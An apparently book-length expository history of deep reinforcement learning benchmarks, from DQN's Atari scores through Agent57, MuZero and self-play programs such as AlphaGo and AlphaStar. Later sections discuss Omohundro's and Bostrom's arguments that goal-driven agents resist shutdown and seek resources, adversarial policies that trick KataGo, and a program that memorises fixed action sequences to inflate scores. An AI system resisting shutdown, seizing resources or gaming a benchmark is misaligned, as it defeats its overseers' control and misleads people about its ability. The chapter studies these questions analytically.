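In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2. The normalised score is (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7) = 399.5 / 30.1, or 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge random play earned 0, the tester 4,366.7 and DQN 0, so the score is 0 / 4,366.7, or 0%. These are among the 2015 scores that *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reprints:

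| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 42,684.1 | 2,539% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,652.3 | 1,975.5 | 121% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,181.8 | 5,286.0 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693.4 | 2,311.0 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 4,366.7 | 0.0 | 0% |

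DQN beat the best earlier RL methods on 43 of the 49 games. Mnih and colleagues counted a score of at least 75% of the human tester's as human-level, and DQN reached that level on 29 games. It outscored the tester on 23.

DQN's average normalised score was 241%, but its median was 93.5%. A few games account for most of the difference. In Video Pinball, the human tester barely beat random play, so the formula divides by the small gap between their scores, and this one game contributes about 52 of the 241 percentage points. The median is less sensitive to such cases, but it can hide complete failures like Montezuma's Revenge. DQN's median fell to 47.5% when other researchers started it from positions in the middle of human games and let it play for longer.

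Montezuma's Revenge is an extreme case of sparse rewards. DQN's occasional random actions almost never get the player across the first room, so the stored steps all have a reward of zero, and the training targets consist only of the network's estimates of the value of later screens.

### One algorithm, forty-nine networks

Both papers stressed that a single method had learned many games. DQN used the same network design, learning procedure and settings for every game. The researchers chose the settings through informal trials on only five of the 49 games. DQN's design assumed that the input would be images, and the only other information it received about a game was the number of available actions, the score and the number of lives left. Earlier Atari agents had relied on more help, such as having the background removed from the image.

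The training procedure was general, but each game had its own network, which started from random weights and became as specialised as Deep Blue. Nothing learned in Breakout carried over to Pong, although both involve hitting a ball with a paddle. A network trained on one could not even be used for the other without modification, because a Breakout network has four outputs and a Pong network has six.

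Under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, a single agent faces every environment and may learn as it goes. The nearest equivalent in the Atari work is the whole DQN algorithm, including its weeks of practice. A network already trained on Breakout would score badly on their measure. Mnih and colleagues cited Legg and Hutter when they described their aim of creating a single algorithm with a wide range of abilities. The *Nature* paper's 19 authors included Legg, as well as Veness and Bellemare from the ALE team.

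### The tunnel in Breakout

DQN's best-known behaviour appeared in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball destroyed bricks from behind. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called strategies like this "surprisingly far-sighted" in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's announcement on Google's research blog.

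Q-learning can produce the tunnel without planning, even though the result looks planned. DQN has no built-in model of the game and does not simulate possible futures and compare them. Suppose the ball gets behind the wall by luck early in training. A run of rewards follows, and the updates raise the estimates for the screens just before it. Later updates then raise the estimates for the screens before those. Eventually, shots at a half-finished tunnel have higher estimates than shots elsewhere, so the agent takes them.

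The network's value estimates, which Mnih and colleagues plotted during a game of Breakout, fit this account. The estimate was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 just before the ball broke through, and above 23 once it had. The estimate rose before the reward came, so the network had learned to predict what usually follows a nearly complete tunnel. This prediction goes beyond the paddle-matching reflex in Pong but falls short of the search that the planners in the ALE paper carried out. The plot cannot rule out a hidden form of look-ahead, such as researchers later found in networks that play Sokoban, but the network could have dug the tunnel without it.

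The *Nature* paper describes the agent's goal as "to select actions in a fashion that maximizes cumulative future reward". This is the usual way to state the learning problem, and the experiments did not test whether a trained network pursues any goal.

### Reception and DeepMind's rise

Plaat, who had worked on game-playing programs since the days when search dominated the field, remembers the 2013 result as a shock. Games researchers had widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and a series of students' theses had seemed to confirm this.

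DeepMind was then a small London company, and the first paper appeared under the name DeepMind Technologies. Google bought the company a month later, in January 2014, and the *Nature* paper appeared under the name Google DeepMind. The timing fits the common story that the Atari results persuaded Google to buy DeepMind, but it doesn't show how much they influenced the decision. Google's interest in general-purpose agents was clear by the following year. Kumaran and Hassabis presented DQN as the first general-purpose agent to learn such a variety of hard tasks directly from pixels. They hoped that this kind of technology would let people ask the Google app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe, and help scientists make sense of data in fields such as climate science and genomics. The Atari results tested neither hope, and both tasks lack the fast simulator and running score that DQN depended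 on.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018) wrote that the number of papers using ALE had "exploded", and named DQN as ALE's much-publicised success. By 2023, when *OCAtari* was published, Atari games had become the most common environments for testing RL algorithms. DeepMind kept building on DQN, which led to Agent57, a much stronger Atari player (DeepMind, 2020). Textbooks now treat DQN as a starting point. Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, places it in a part called "The Birth of Deep Reinforcement Learning".

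## Higher scores on 57 Atari games (2015 to 2023)

After the *Nature* paper, researchers usually tested ideas for improving DQN on 57 Atari games. They reported one score per game, then a mean or median human-normalised score. The shared table made it easy to see which method was ahead, but Castro argues that it drew RL researchers towards raising scores and away from explaining how their agents learn. Some gains had little to do with new ideas. For example, DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced its optimiser (the routine that turns errors into weight changes) with a newer standard one.

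Many papers summarised their results by the median score across the 57 games, but an agent can fail completely at its worst 28 games without lowering the median. Researchers who wanted a higher median therefore had little reason to work on hard games such as Montezuma's Revenge.

### Rainbow: six improvements in one agent

By 2017, researchers had proposed many separate improvements to DQN, but it was unclear which of them worked well together. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of them in one agent and then removed them one at a time.

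| Improvement | What it changes | Median of DQN with it | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Double Q-learning | One copy of the network picks the next action and another estimates its value, which reduces overestimates | 117% | Little change |
| Prioritised replay | The agent replays a stored step more often if its estimate was far from the target | 140%* | Large drop |
| Dueling networks | The network estimates separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds | 151%* | Little change |
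| Multi-step targets | Targets add up the real rewards of several steps before relying on an estimate | not tested alone | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | The network predicts how likely each size of return is, not just the average | 164% | Clear drop, but only later in training |
| Noisy networks | Adjustable noise inside the network replaces the fixed share of random actions | 118% | Drop overall, with gains in some games |

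*Also includes double Q-learning.

Rainbow's median score was 223%, against 79% for DQN. DQN's earlier median of 93.5% covered only 49 games. In a full run of 200 million frames, Rainbow matched DQN's final result after 7 million, which took less than ten hours on a single graphics processor. When Hessel and colleagues started the agents from positions in human games, the medians fell to 153% and 68%. They treated this kind of drop as a measure of how much an agent had overfitted to its own usual lines of play.

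The removal tests showed that the gains do not simply add up. Double Q-learning raised DQN's median by 38 points, but removing it from Rainbow made little difference. Hessel and colleagues suggested that Rainbow's distributional part already limits overestimates because it can only predict returns between −10 and +10.

Rainbow's six changes to DQN all help the network estimate values or explore. None adds a model of the game or a search through possible futures, so Rainbow's higher scores are no better evidence than DQN's that a trained network pursues a goal.

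### OpenAI Gym

In 2016 the research company OpenAI released Gym, a free toolkit that gave many tasks the same programming interface. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes two basic commands. "Reset" starts an episode and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward, a signal for whether the episode has ended, and some extra information. The first release included the Atari games through ALE, as well as Go, simulated robots and small exercises such as adding numbers. Researchers could therefore try an agent on a new kind of task without writing new code to connect the two.

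Gym's website had a public scoreboard for each task. Brockman and colleagues said they wanted to encourage people to share code and ideas rather than compete. They asked users to explain their methods, partly because Gym had no hidden test set. Without one, people had to read the code to judge whether somebody had tuned an algorithm to the tasks on the scoreboard.

Gym's interface became widely used. *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) considers no discussion of experiments in the field complete without Gym. In *Gymnasium* (2024), Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues call Gym the de facto standard and present its maintained successor. Gymnasium also distinguishes the end of a task from the end of the time allowed for it, which Gym had blurred. In a race of fixed length, it doesn't matter if a car is about to crash as it crosses the finishing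 line. But if only the time allowed has run out, the agent should learn to drive as though the race will continue.

Gym standardises the environment but not the agent. A user can pass each reward to the agent as an input, or give the agent only the observations and send the rewards to the training algorithm.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge the player explores an underground temple, collecting keys and treasure. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope and get past a rolling skull. The player loses a life for most mistakes. Even with perfect play, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

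Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a player who moves at random gets the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. DQN's memory of a million steps would therefore hold only a handful of rewarded steps, even if the agent played at random throughout. Burda and colleagues add that poor exploration may not be the whole explanation, because some later agents reliably reached about 2,500 points without a special exploration method.

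One remedy is an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The agent trains on *e* + *i*, where *e* is the reward from the game and *i* is the bonus. In a small problem, the program can count the agent's visits to each situation and shrink the bonus with each visit. But Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so almost every screen would count as new.

**Pseudo-counts.** Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, solved this problem with a model that estimates how probable each screen is, given the screens so far. Let ρ be a screen's probability before the model learns from it, and ρ′ its probability just afterwards. The pseudo-count is

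N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.0198, the pseudo-count N̂ is 1, as though the agent had seen the screen once before. If it rises only from 0.05 to 0.05095, N̂ is about 50. Seeing one screen also raises the probability of similar screens, so a screen can have a high pseudo-count even if the agent has never seen that exact image. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.007 for a pseudo-count of 50.

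With this bonus, a version of DQN learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points, although the average was lower. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a simpler way to estimate the counts and still used Montezuma's Revenge as a test.

Random network distillation, introduced by Burda and colleagues, uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent sees more like them.

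The numbers are meaningless, but they depend only on the current screen, so randomness in what happens next does not make them harder to predict. An agent that instead earns a bonus for failing to predict what happens next may get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static. Burda and colleagues observed this in Montezuma's Revenge. Their test software sometimes repeated the previous action, so an agent at the edge of a room could not predict whether its next step would take it across. An agent with this kind of bonus went back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. An agent using random network distillation averaged 8,152, above the human average of 4,753 that researchers used at the time.

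Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no reward from the game, and some still scored highly. In the best setting, four out of five runs had a top score of 6,700, because an agent earns points for collecting the keys and opening the doors it needs to reach new rooms.

The agents that did receive the game's reward often jumped back and forth over a moving skull once they had collected the points they could reliably get. Burda and colleagues suggested that this kept earning a bonus because such dangerous moments stay rare in an agent's experience. The agents also seldom finished the level, which has six doors and only four keys. The player must leave two easy doors shut, giving up an immediate reward, to save keys for the last two.

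### Go-Explore: returning to promising places

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, identified two weaknesses in earlier exploration methods. An agent may lose track of a promising place after its bonus there has run out. It may also fail to get back there, because the random actions it uses to explore interfere with the difficult route. Their method, Go-Explore, deals with both by repeating four steps:

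1. Choose a situation from an archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, for example with 100 random actions.
4. Add any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. If the agent has found a better route to an old one, replace the old route.

Go-Explore keeps its archive small by shrinking and simplifying each screen until similar screens look the same, then storing them as one entry. In the main experiments, it returned to a situation by loading a saved state of the emulator. This produced a fixed list of actions that would fail if anything in the game changed, so Ecoffet and colleagues used the best lists as demonstrations to train a neural network. The network then played without saved states and with the random repetition of actions switched on.

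This network averaged 43,791 points. The best earlier methods with exploration bonuses had averaged about 11,500, according to *Go-Explore* (2019), an earlier paper on the method. The score rose to 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million, when the archive replaced shrunken screens with facts about the game (the player's room and position, the level and the keys held). Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a version that could not load saved states and had to return to them by playing.

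| Method | Average score | Special access |
|---|---:|---|
| DQN | 0 | None |
| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 | None |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | None |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,791 | Saved emulator states during exploration |
| Go-Explore, playing its way back | 97,728 | Facts about the game |
| Go-Explore, full access | 1,731,645 | Saved emulator states and facts about the game |
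| Human average | 4,753 | |

These scores do not measure a single ability. Saved states remove much of the difficulty, because the agent has to survive each dangerous passage only once. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that many applications of RL already involve training in simulators, which can also save and load states. Their argument is reasonable for a simulated robot arm, which they also tested, but not for a task that has no simulator.

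### Agent57: above the human baseline on every game

By 2020 the best agents had median scores above 1,000%, but each still failed at several games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) therefore gave more weight to the capped mean, which counts any score above 100% as exactly 100%. An agent reaches a capped mean of 100% only if it matches the human baseline on every game, and DeepMind's Agent57 was the first to do so.

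Games differ in how much exploration they need and in how far ahead their rewards lie. Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies in a shared system of networks. Each policy *j* trains on *e* + β_j *i*, where *e* is the game's reward, *i* is an exploration bonus and β_j is that policy's weight for the bonus. Each policy also has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, which corresponds to a horizon of roughly 100 to 10,000 steps.

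At the start of each episode, a separate procedure picks one of the 32 policies. It averages each policy's game score over the most recent episodes, without the bonus or the discount, adds a margin for policies it has rarely tried, and picks the policy with the highest total. During training it instead picks at random half the time, in case a policy that used to do badly has improved. In Skiing it soon settled on a high discount factor. In Gravitar it began with policies that explored a lot and later moved to ones that concentrated on points.

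The bonus can conflict with the score. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues illustrate this with an empty room containing one coin, which earns a point and ends the episode. A policy that maximises only points should go straight to the coin. With a large enough bonus, the best policy is to avoid the coin and visit the rest of the room. For this reason, Agent57 estimates the game's reward and the bonus with separate networks.

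Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for the last, Skiing. That is about 41 years of continuous play, compared with the human tester's two hours of practice. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57's tests did not randomly repeat actions, which made them easier than the standard many researchers had adopted by then.

### MuZero: planning with a learned model

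DeepMind's MuZero, first described in 2019, looks ahead before each move. Its predecessor AlphaZero did the same in board games but needed the exact rules. MuZero learns its own model of the game, which has three parts:

- One part turns the recent screens into an internal state, a list of numbers.
- Another takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next internal state.
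- The last takes an internal state and estimates its value and which actions look promising.

Suppose MuZero predicts that moving left gives no reward and leads to a state worth 5, while moving right gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, left is worth 4.95 and right 3.97, so MuZero searches further along moves that begin with left. If it predicts a lost life two moves later, its estimate for left falls and it searches more along right. In Atari, MuZero extends its search 50 times in this way before each move, then chooses mainly among the actions it has searched most.

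Training adjusts MuZero's three parts together to make their predictions of reward, value and promising actions accurate. The internal state can leave out anything that does not help with these predictions, and MuZero never has to predict what the screen will look like.

Like Samuel's checkers program, MuZero is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and its designers built in both the search and the objective. But MuZero had to learn how the game responds to actions and what earns reward, which Samuel's program did not.

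In Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues' comparison, MuZero had the highest mean and median but fell short of the human baseline on six games:

| Agent | Games above human | Mean | Median | Capped mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MuZero | 51 | 5,662% | 2,382% | 89.9% |
| Agent57 | 57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 100% |

MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider but did no better than random play in Venture. Planning could not make up for poor exploration, because a model learned from experience is unlikely to predict a reward that the agent has never found. Agent57 has no built-in look-ahead but passed the baseline on every game, so the number of games an agent has mastered is a poor guide to whether it plans.

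### Learning from two hours of play

Once agents could beat the human baseline, many researchers turned to how much practice the agents needed. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) introduced MEME, a version of Agent57 modified to learn from less experience. For example, MEME uses each piece of experience to train all of its policies, while Agent57 trains only the policy that collected it. MEME passed the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play.

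A much stricter test from 2019 limits an agent to 100,000 steps in each game and usually covers 26 of the easier games. At four frames a step, this is a little under two hours of play per game.

The researchers who proposed the test also introduced SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict the next screens of a game and does most of its practice inside those predictions. They reported that it beat Rainbow, but Castro recounts that other researchers then showed Rainbow was significantly stronger when properly tuned. *CURL* (2020) describes this stronger version as the same algorithm with settings chosen for 100,000 steps. At least part of SimPLe's apparent lead therefore came from Rainbow's poor tuning rather than from the benefits of learning a model.

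EfficientZero (2021) adapted MuZero to the test. Among other changes, it trains the model's predicted internal state to match the one the model computes from the real next screen. Its mean score was 194% and its median 109%, both above the human baseline.

BBF, short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", reached a similar level in 2023 without a model or search. It is based on DQN but has a much larger network, trains on each stored step many more times, and periodically resets part of its weights so that it does not get stuck with what it learned early on. Castro notes that BBF was also run well beyond 100,000 steps to check that it kept improving.

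Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games where rewards are easy to find. They doubt that an agent learning from scratch could solve some of the other games in so little time. Success on this test therefore does not replace success on all 57 games.

DreamerV3 (2023) was designed for a wide range of tasks, and it used the same settings to learn more than 150 of them, including Atari games and simulated robot control. Like SimPLe, it learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on sequences the model generates, but it predicts compact internal states instead of full screens. It chooses actions directly from the policy, without search. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a hand-designed curriculum. On Atari, it scored higher than MuZero with 200 million frames per game and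 used much less computing power, but it scored lower than EfficientZero on the 100,000-step test.

The best recent Atari result depends on the measure. MEME stands out for passing the human baseline on every game after only 390 million frames of practice. On the 100,000-step test, EfficientZero V2 (2024) scored higher than both EfficientZero and BBF. According to Castro, further gains had become so hard by 2025 that many researchers considered the benchmark saturated, which gave them a reason to move to others where progress was easier to show.

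## Self-play in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II (from 2016)

In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does, whereas the opponent in Atari Pong follows the same fixed rule however good the agent becomes. The two sides stay roughly equal, so even a beginner wins about half its games and can learn from the difference between its wins and losses. TD-Gammon had learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s. From 2016, DeepMind and OpenAI applied self-play to much harder games and beat some of the best human players.

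The reward also differs from that in Atari, where agents collect points that are the goal only by convention. DeepMind's Go programs receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ends, and winning is also what human players care about.

### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can search every line of play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. The policy network gives each move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop before the end of the game.

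AlphaGo's training began with a network that learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against its own earlier versions, and training made the moves from won games more likely. The copy beat the original network in more than 80% of games. Finally, the value network learned to predict the winner of the copy's self-play games.

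During a match, AlphaGo simulates many possible continuations. At each position *s* in a simulation, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, and P is the move's probability according to the policy network. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A eight times and move B once. If A has an average of 0.5 and a probability of 0.6, its total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/9 = 0.7. If B has an average of 0.4 and a probability of 0.3, its total is 0.4 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.85, so the next simulation tries B. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search goes back to A.

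When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. After the simulations, it plays the move it tried most often. The network that imitated humans worked better inside this search than the stronger self-play network, so self-play helped mainly through the value network. Silver and colleagues suggested that the imitation network did better because humans consider a wider variety of promising moves.

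AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and, in October 2015, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. According to Plaat, experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), which introduced the program, describes this kind of learning as a long-standing goal of AI. The program started from random play, used a single network to propose moves and evaluate positions, and did no playouts. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

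Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. The search looks ahead, so it usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess. Training therefore moves the network's guess towards the search's choice, and the next search starts from a better guess. The loss is

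l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the game's result, z, with the network's prediction, v. The second compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the share of simulations the search gave each move, π. The last term keeps the weights, θ, small. Suppose there are two moves, and the network gives them 10% and 90% while the search gives them 60% and 40%. The second term is then about 1.42. It falls to its minimum, about 0.67, when the network also gives 60% and 40%.

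AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each game, with a minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games during that time. In play it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Like DQN, AlphaZero used the same method for each game but trained a separate network for each one.

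### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and sees only the parts of the map near their own team. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, chose about 20,000 actions for each hero in a typical 45-minute game.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe rewarding OpenAI Five for events such as heroes dying and resources being collected, as well as for winning. They chose these events using their own knowledge of the game and found the added rewards important for successful training. They also subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss.

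OpenAI simplified Dota 2 and wrote parts of the program by hand. The program could handle only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the team removed items that let a player control several units at once. Scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities. The program received about 16,000 values describing the game all at once instead of seeing the screen, whereas a human has to click around the map to find the same information.

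OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. The team changed the game or the network more than twenty times during training and carried over what the program had learned.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The wins include 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, but without those the figure is still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

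### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. New strategies are hard to discover by trial and error. For example, a program that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first starts building aircraft, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

DeepMind therefore started from human play. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. During RL, AlphaStar was rewarded mainly for winning, with no discount. It also earned extra rewards for following strategies taken from human games, and was penalised for departing from the imitation network's choices. In a smaller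 experiment, agents that used human data in all these ways reached a rating of 1,540. Those without human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent.

StarCraft II also exposes a weakness of self-play. As in rock-paper-scissors, strategy A can beat B and B beat C while C beats A, so a program can keep beating its latest version without getting better overall. DeepMind addressed this with a league of almost 900 saved players. The main agents practised most against the players they found hardest to beat, while others, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league.

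After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on StarCraft II's European server. DeepMind announced it as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without game restrictions (*AlphaStar*, 2019). It played through a camera view and with a limited rate of action, conditions that a professional player had approved. Vinyals and colleagues noted that, because it played under anonymous accounts, the test did not measure whether people could learn to exploit it over repeated games.

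### What the researchers concluded

Plaat recalls that after AlphaGo's wins, audiences wanted to know whether computers had finally become intelligent. The researchers' published conclusions were more limited. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) described games as a testing ground for more flexible algorithms. The AlphaGo paper ended with the hope that AI could now reach human level in other domains that had seemed intractable. In 2017, Silver and Hassabis called AlphaGo Zero a critical step towards AI that could help with humanity's most important challenges, and suggested applying similar techniques to protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials.

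Vinyals and colleagues wrote that general-purpose learning methods might have a substantial effect on real problems, because personal assistants, self-driving cars and robots also have to act on incomplete information. Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work on any continuous game between two teams, provided researchers could run hundreds of thousands of simulations in parallel. Those conditions exclude most of what a personal assistant does. None of these papers claimed that its program was generally intelligent. Silver later co-wrote "Reward is enough" (2021), which argued much more broadly that maximising reward could produce general intelligence.

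### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a free Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, specifically to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed during this training. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position, and their search used it to predict KataGo's replies.

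The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary was then ahead on points under the rules KataGo was trained for. Training this adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained a new adversary against the patched version. The new adversary exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and not respond when the whole ring was in danger of capture.

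| Adversary | KataGo version | KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Passing trick | Original | None | 99.9% |
| Ring trick | Patched | None | 100% |
| Ring trick | Patched | 4,096 positions | 95.7% |
| Ring trick | Original | 10 million positions | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching more helped it against the attack, but even at 10 million positions per move it lost most of its games. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

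Both adversaries lose to amateurs, so they found specific flaws in KataGo without becoming good at Go. Self-play tends to correct mistakes that copies of the program can easily exploit, but KataGo's copies evidently did not expose this one. Wang and colleagues also tried a more general defence, training KataGo on games against the attack, but the core weakness remained.

### Nim: winning without the rule

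In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play follows a simple rule, which is to leave an even number of 1s in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. Heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The first and last columns each contain an odd number of 1s, and removing the heap of 9 makes every column even.

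In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim. The value network correctly identified the winning player in about 90% of positions with five heaps and just over 60% with six, but its accuracy was close to chance with seven. In one five-heap position, the policy network gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%. The search ran more than four million simulations and tried the only winning move about nine times, although the game has just 3,840 possible positions.

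Zhou and Riis blame the difficulty of learning parity (whether a count is odd or even). Part of a Go board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but if one heap in Nim is hidden, the others may give no clue. Two control experiments support this explanation. When they replaced the networks with tables that stored each position separately, the program chose the right move about twice as often in five-heap Nim, but was no better at judging who was winning. When they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which removes the need for parity, the network found the best strategy within ten rounds of training. That version is also much simpler, since the best move is always to take one counter.

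The program was small, and Zhou and Riis do not claim to have shown that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim. *NIM*, a follow-up page on the research, describes a network that also receives the previous position as input and can learn to respond to the latest change instead of working out parity from scratch. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) adds that the results do not diminish self-play's achievements in chess and Go.

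Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it can get the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can steer games towards positions it knows. KataGo is not even a champion by this definition, because it loses to Wang and colleagues' adversaries from the normal starting position.

### A goal that stays on the board

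AlphaGo, AlphaZero and KataGo are among the clearest real examples of goal-pursuing agents. They simulate how a game might continue and choose the moves that turn out best. Like Samuel's checkers program and MuZero, they are optimisers by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, with a search and an objective that their designers built in. KataGo fits the definition despite its defeats, because it was still searching for a win when it misjudged the ring.

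These programs show that a goal-maximising design can work extremely well, but they do not show that training a network on reward will turn it into a goal-maximiser. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar choose actions directly from a policy, with no built-in search, so match results alone cannot show whether they plan.

The Go programs' goal is confined to the game because the designers defined the problem that way. In the AlphaGo paper, a state is a board position and whose turn it is, an action is a legal move, and the reward depends only on the final position. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot therefore applies to AlphaGo no more than to TD-Gammon. AlphaGo's search contains no position where somebody switches it off, and no move that could prevent it. More computing power would help it win, since the version that ran on many machines beat the single-machine version in 77% of games. But no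 legal move in Go obtains another computer, so a stronger AlphaGo would still search only Go positions.

Dota 2 and StarCraft II let players acquire resources, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both learned to do so. This is weak evidence for Bostrom's prediction that agents with many different goals will seek resources, because OpenAI rewarded resource collection directly and AlphaStar began by copying humans who gathered resources.

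## What a high Atari score shows (2017 to 2026)

In 2020 Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. How much that proves depends on the test's rules, how many times the researchers trained the agent, and who set the human baseline. It also depends on whether an agent can still play when something in the game changes, which the standard test does not measure.

### Memorising a game

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so in the original ALE each game began in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always produced the same result. An agent could get a high score by memorising one good sequence and ignoring the screen.

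In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the Brute, a program that exploits this. It records every line of play and repeats the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action in case that leads to something better. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

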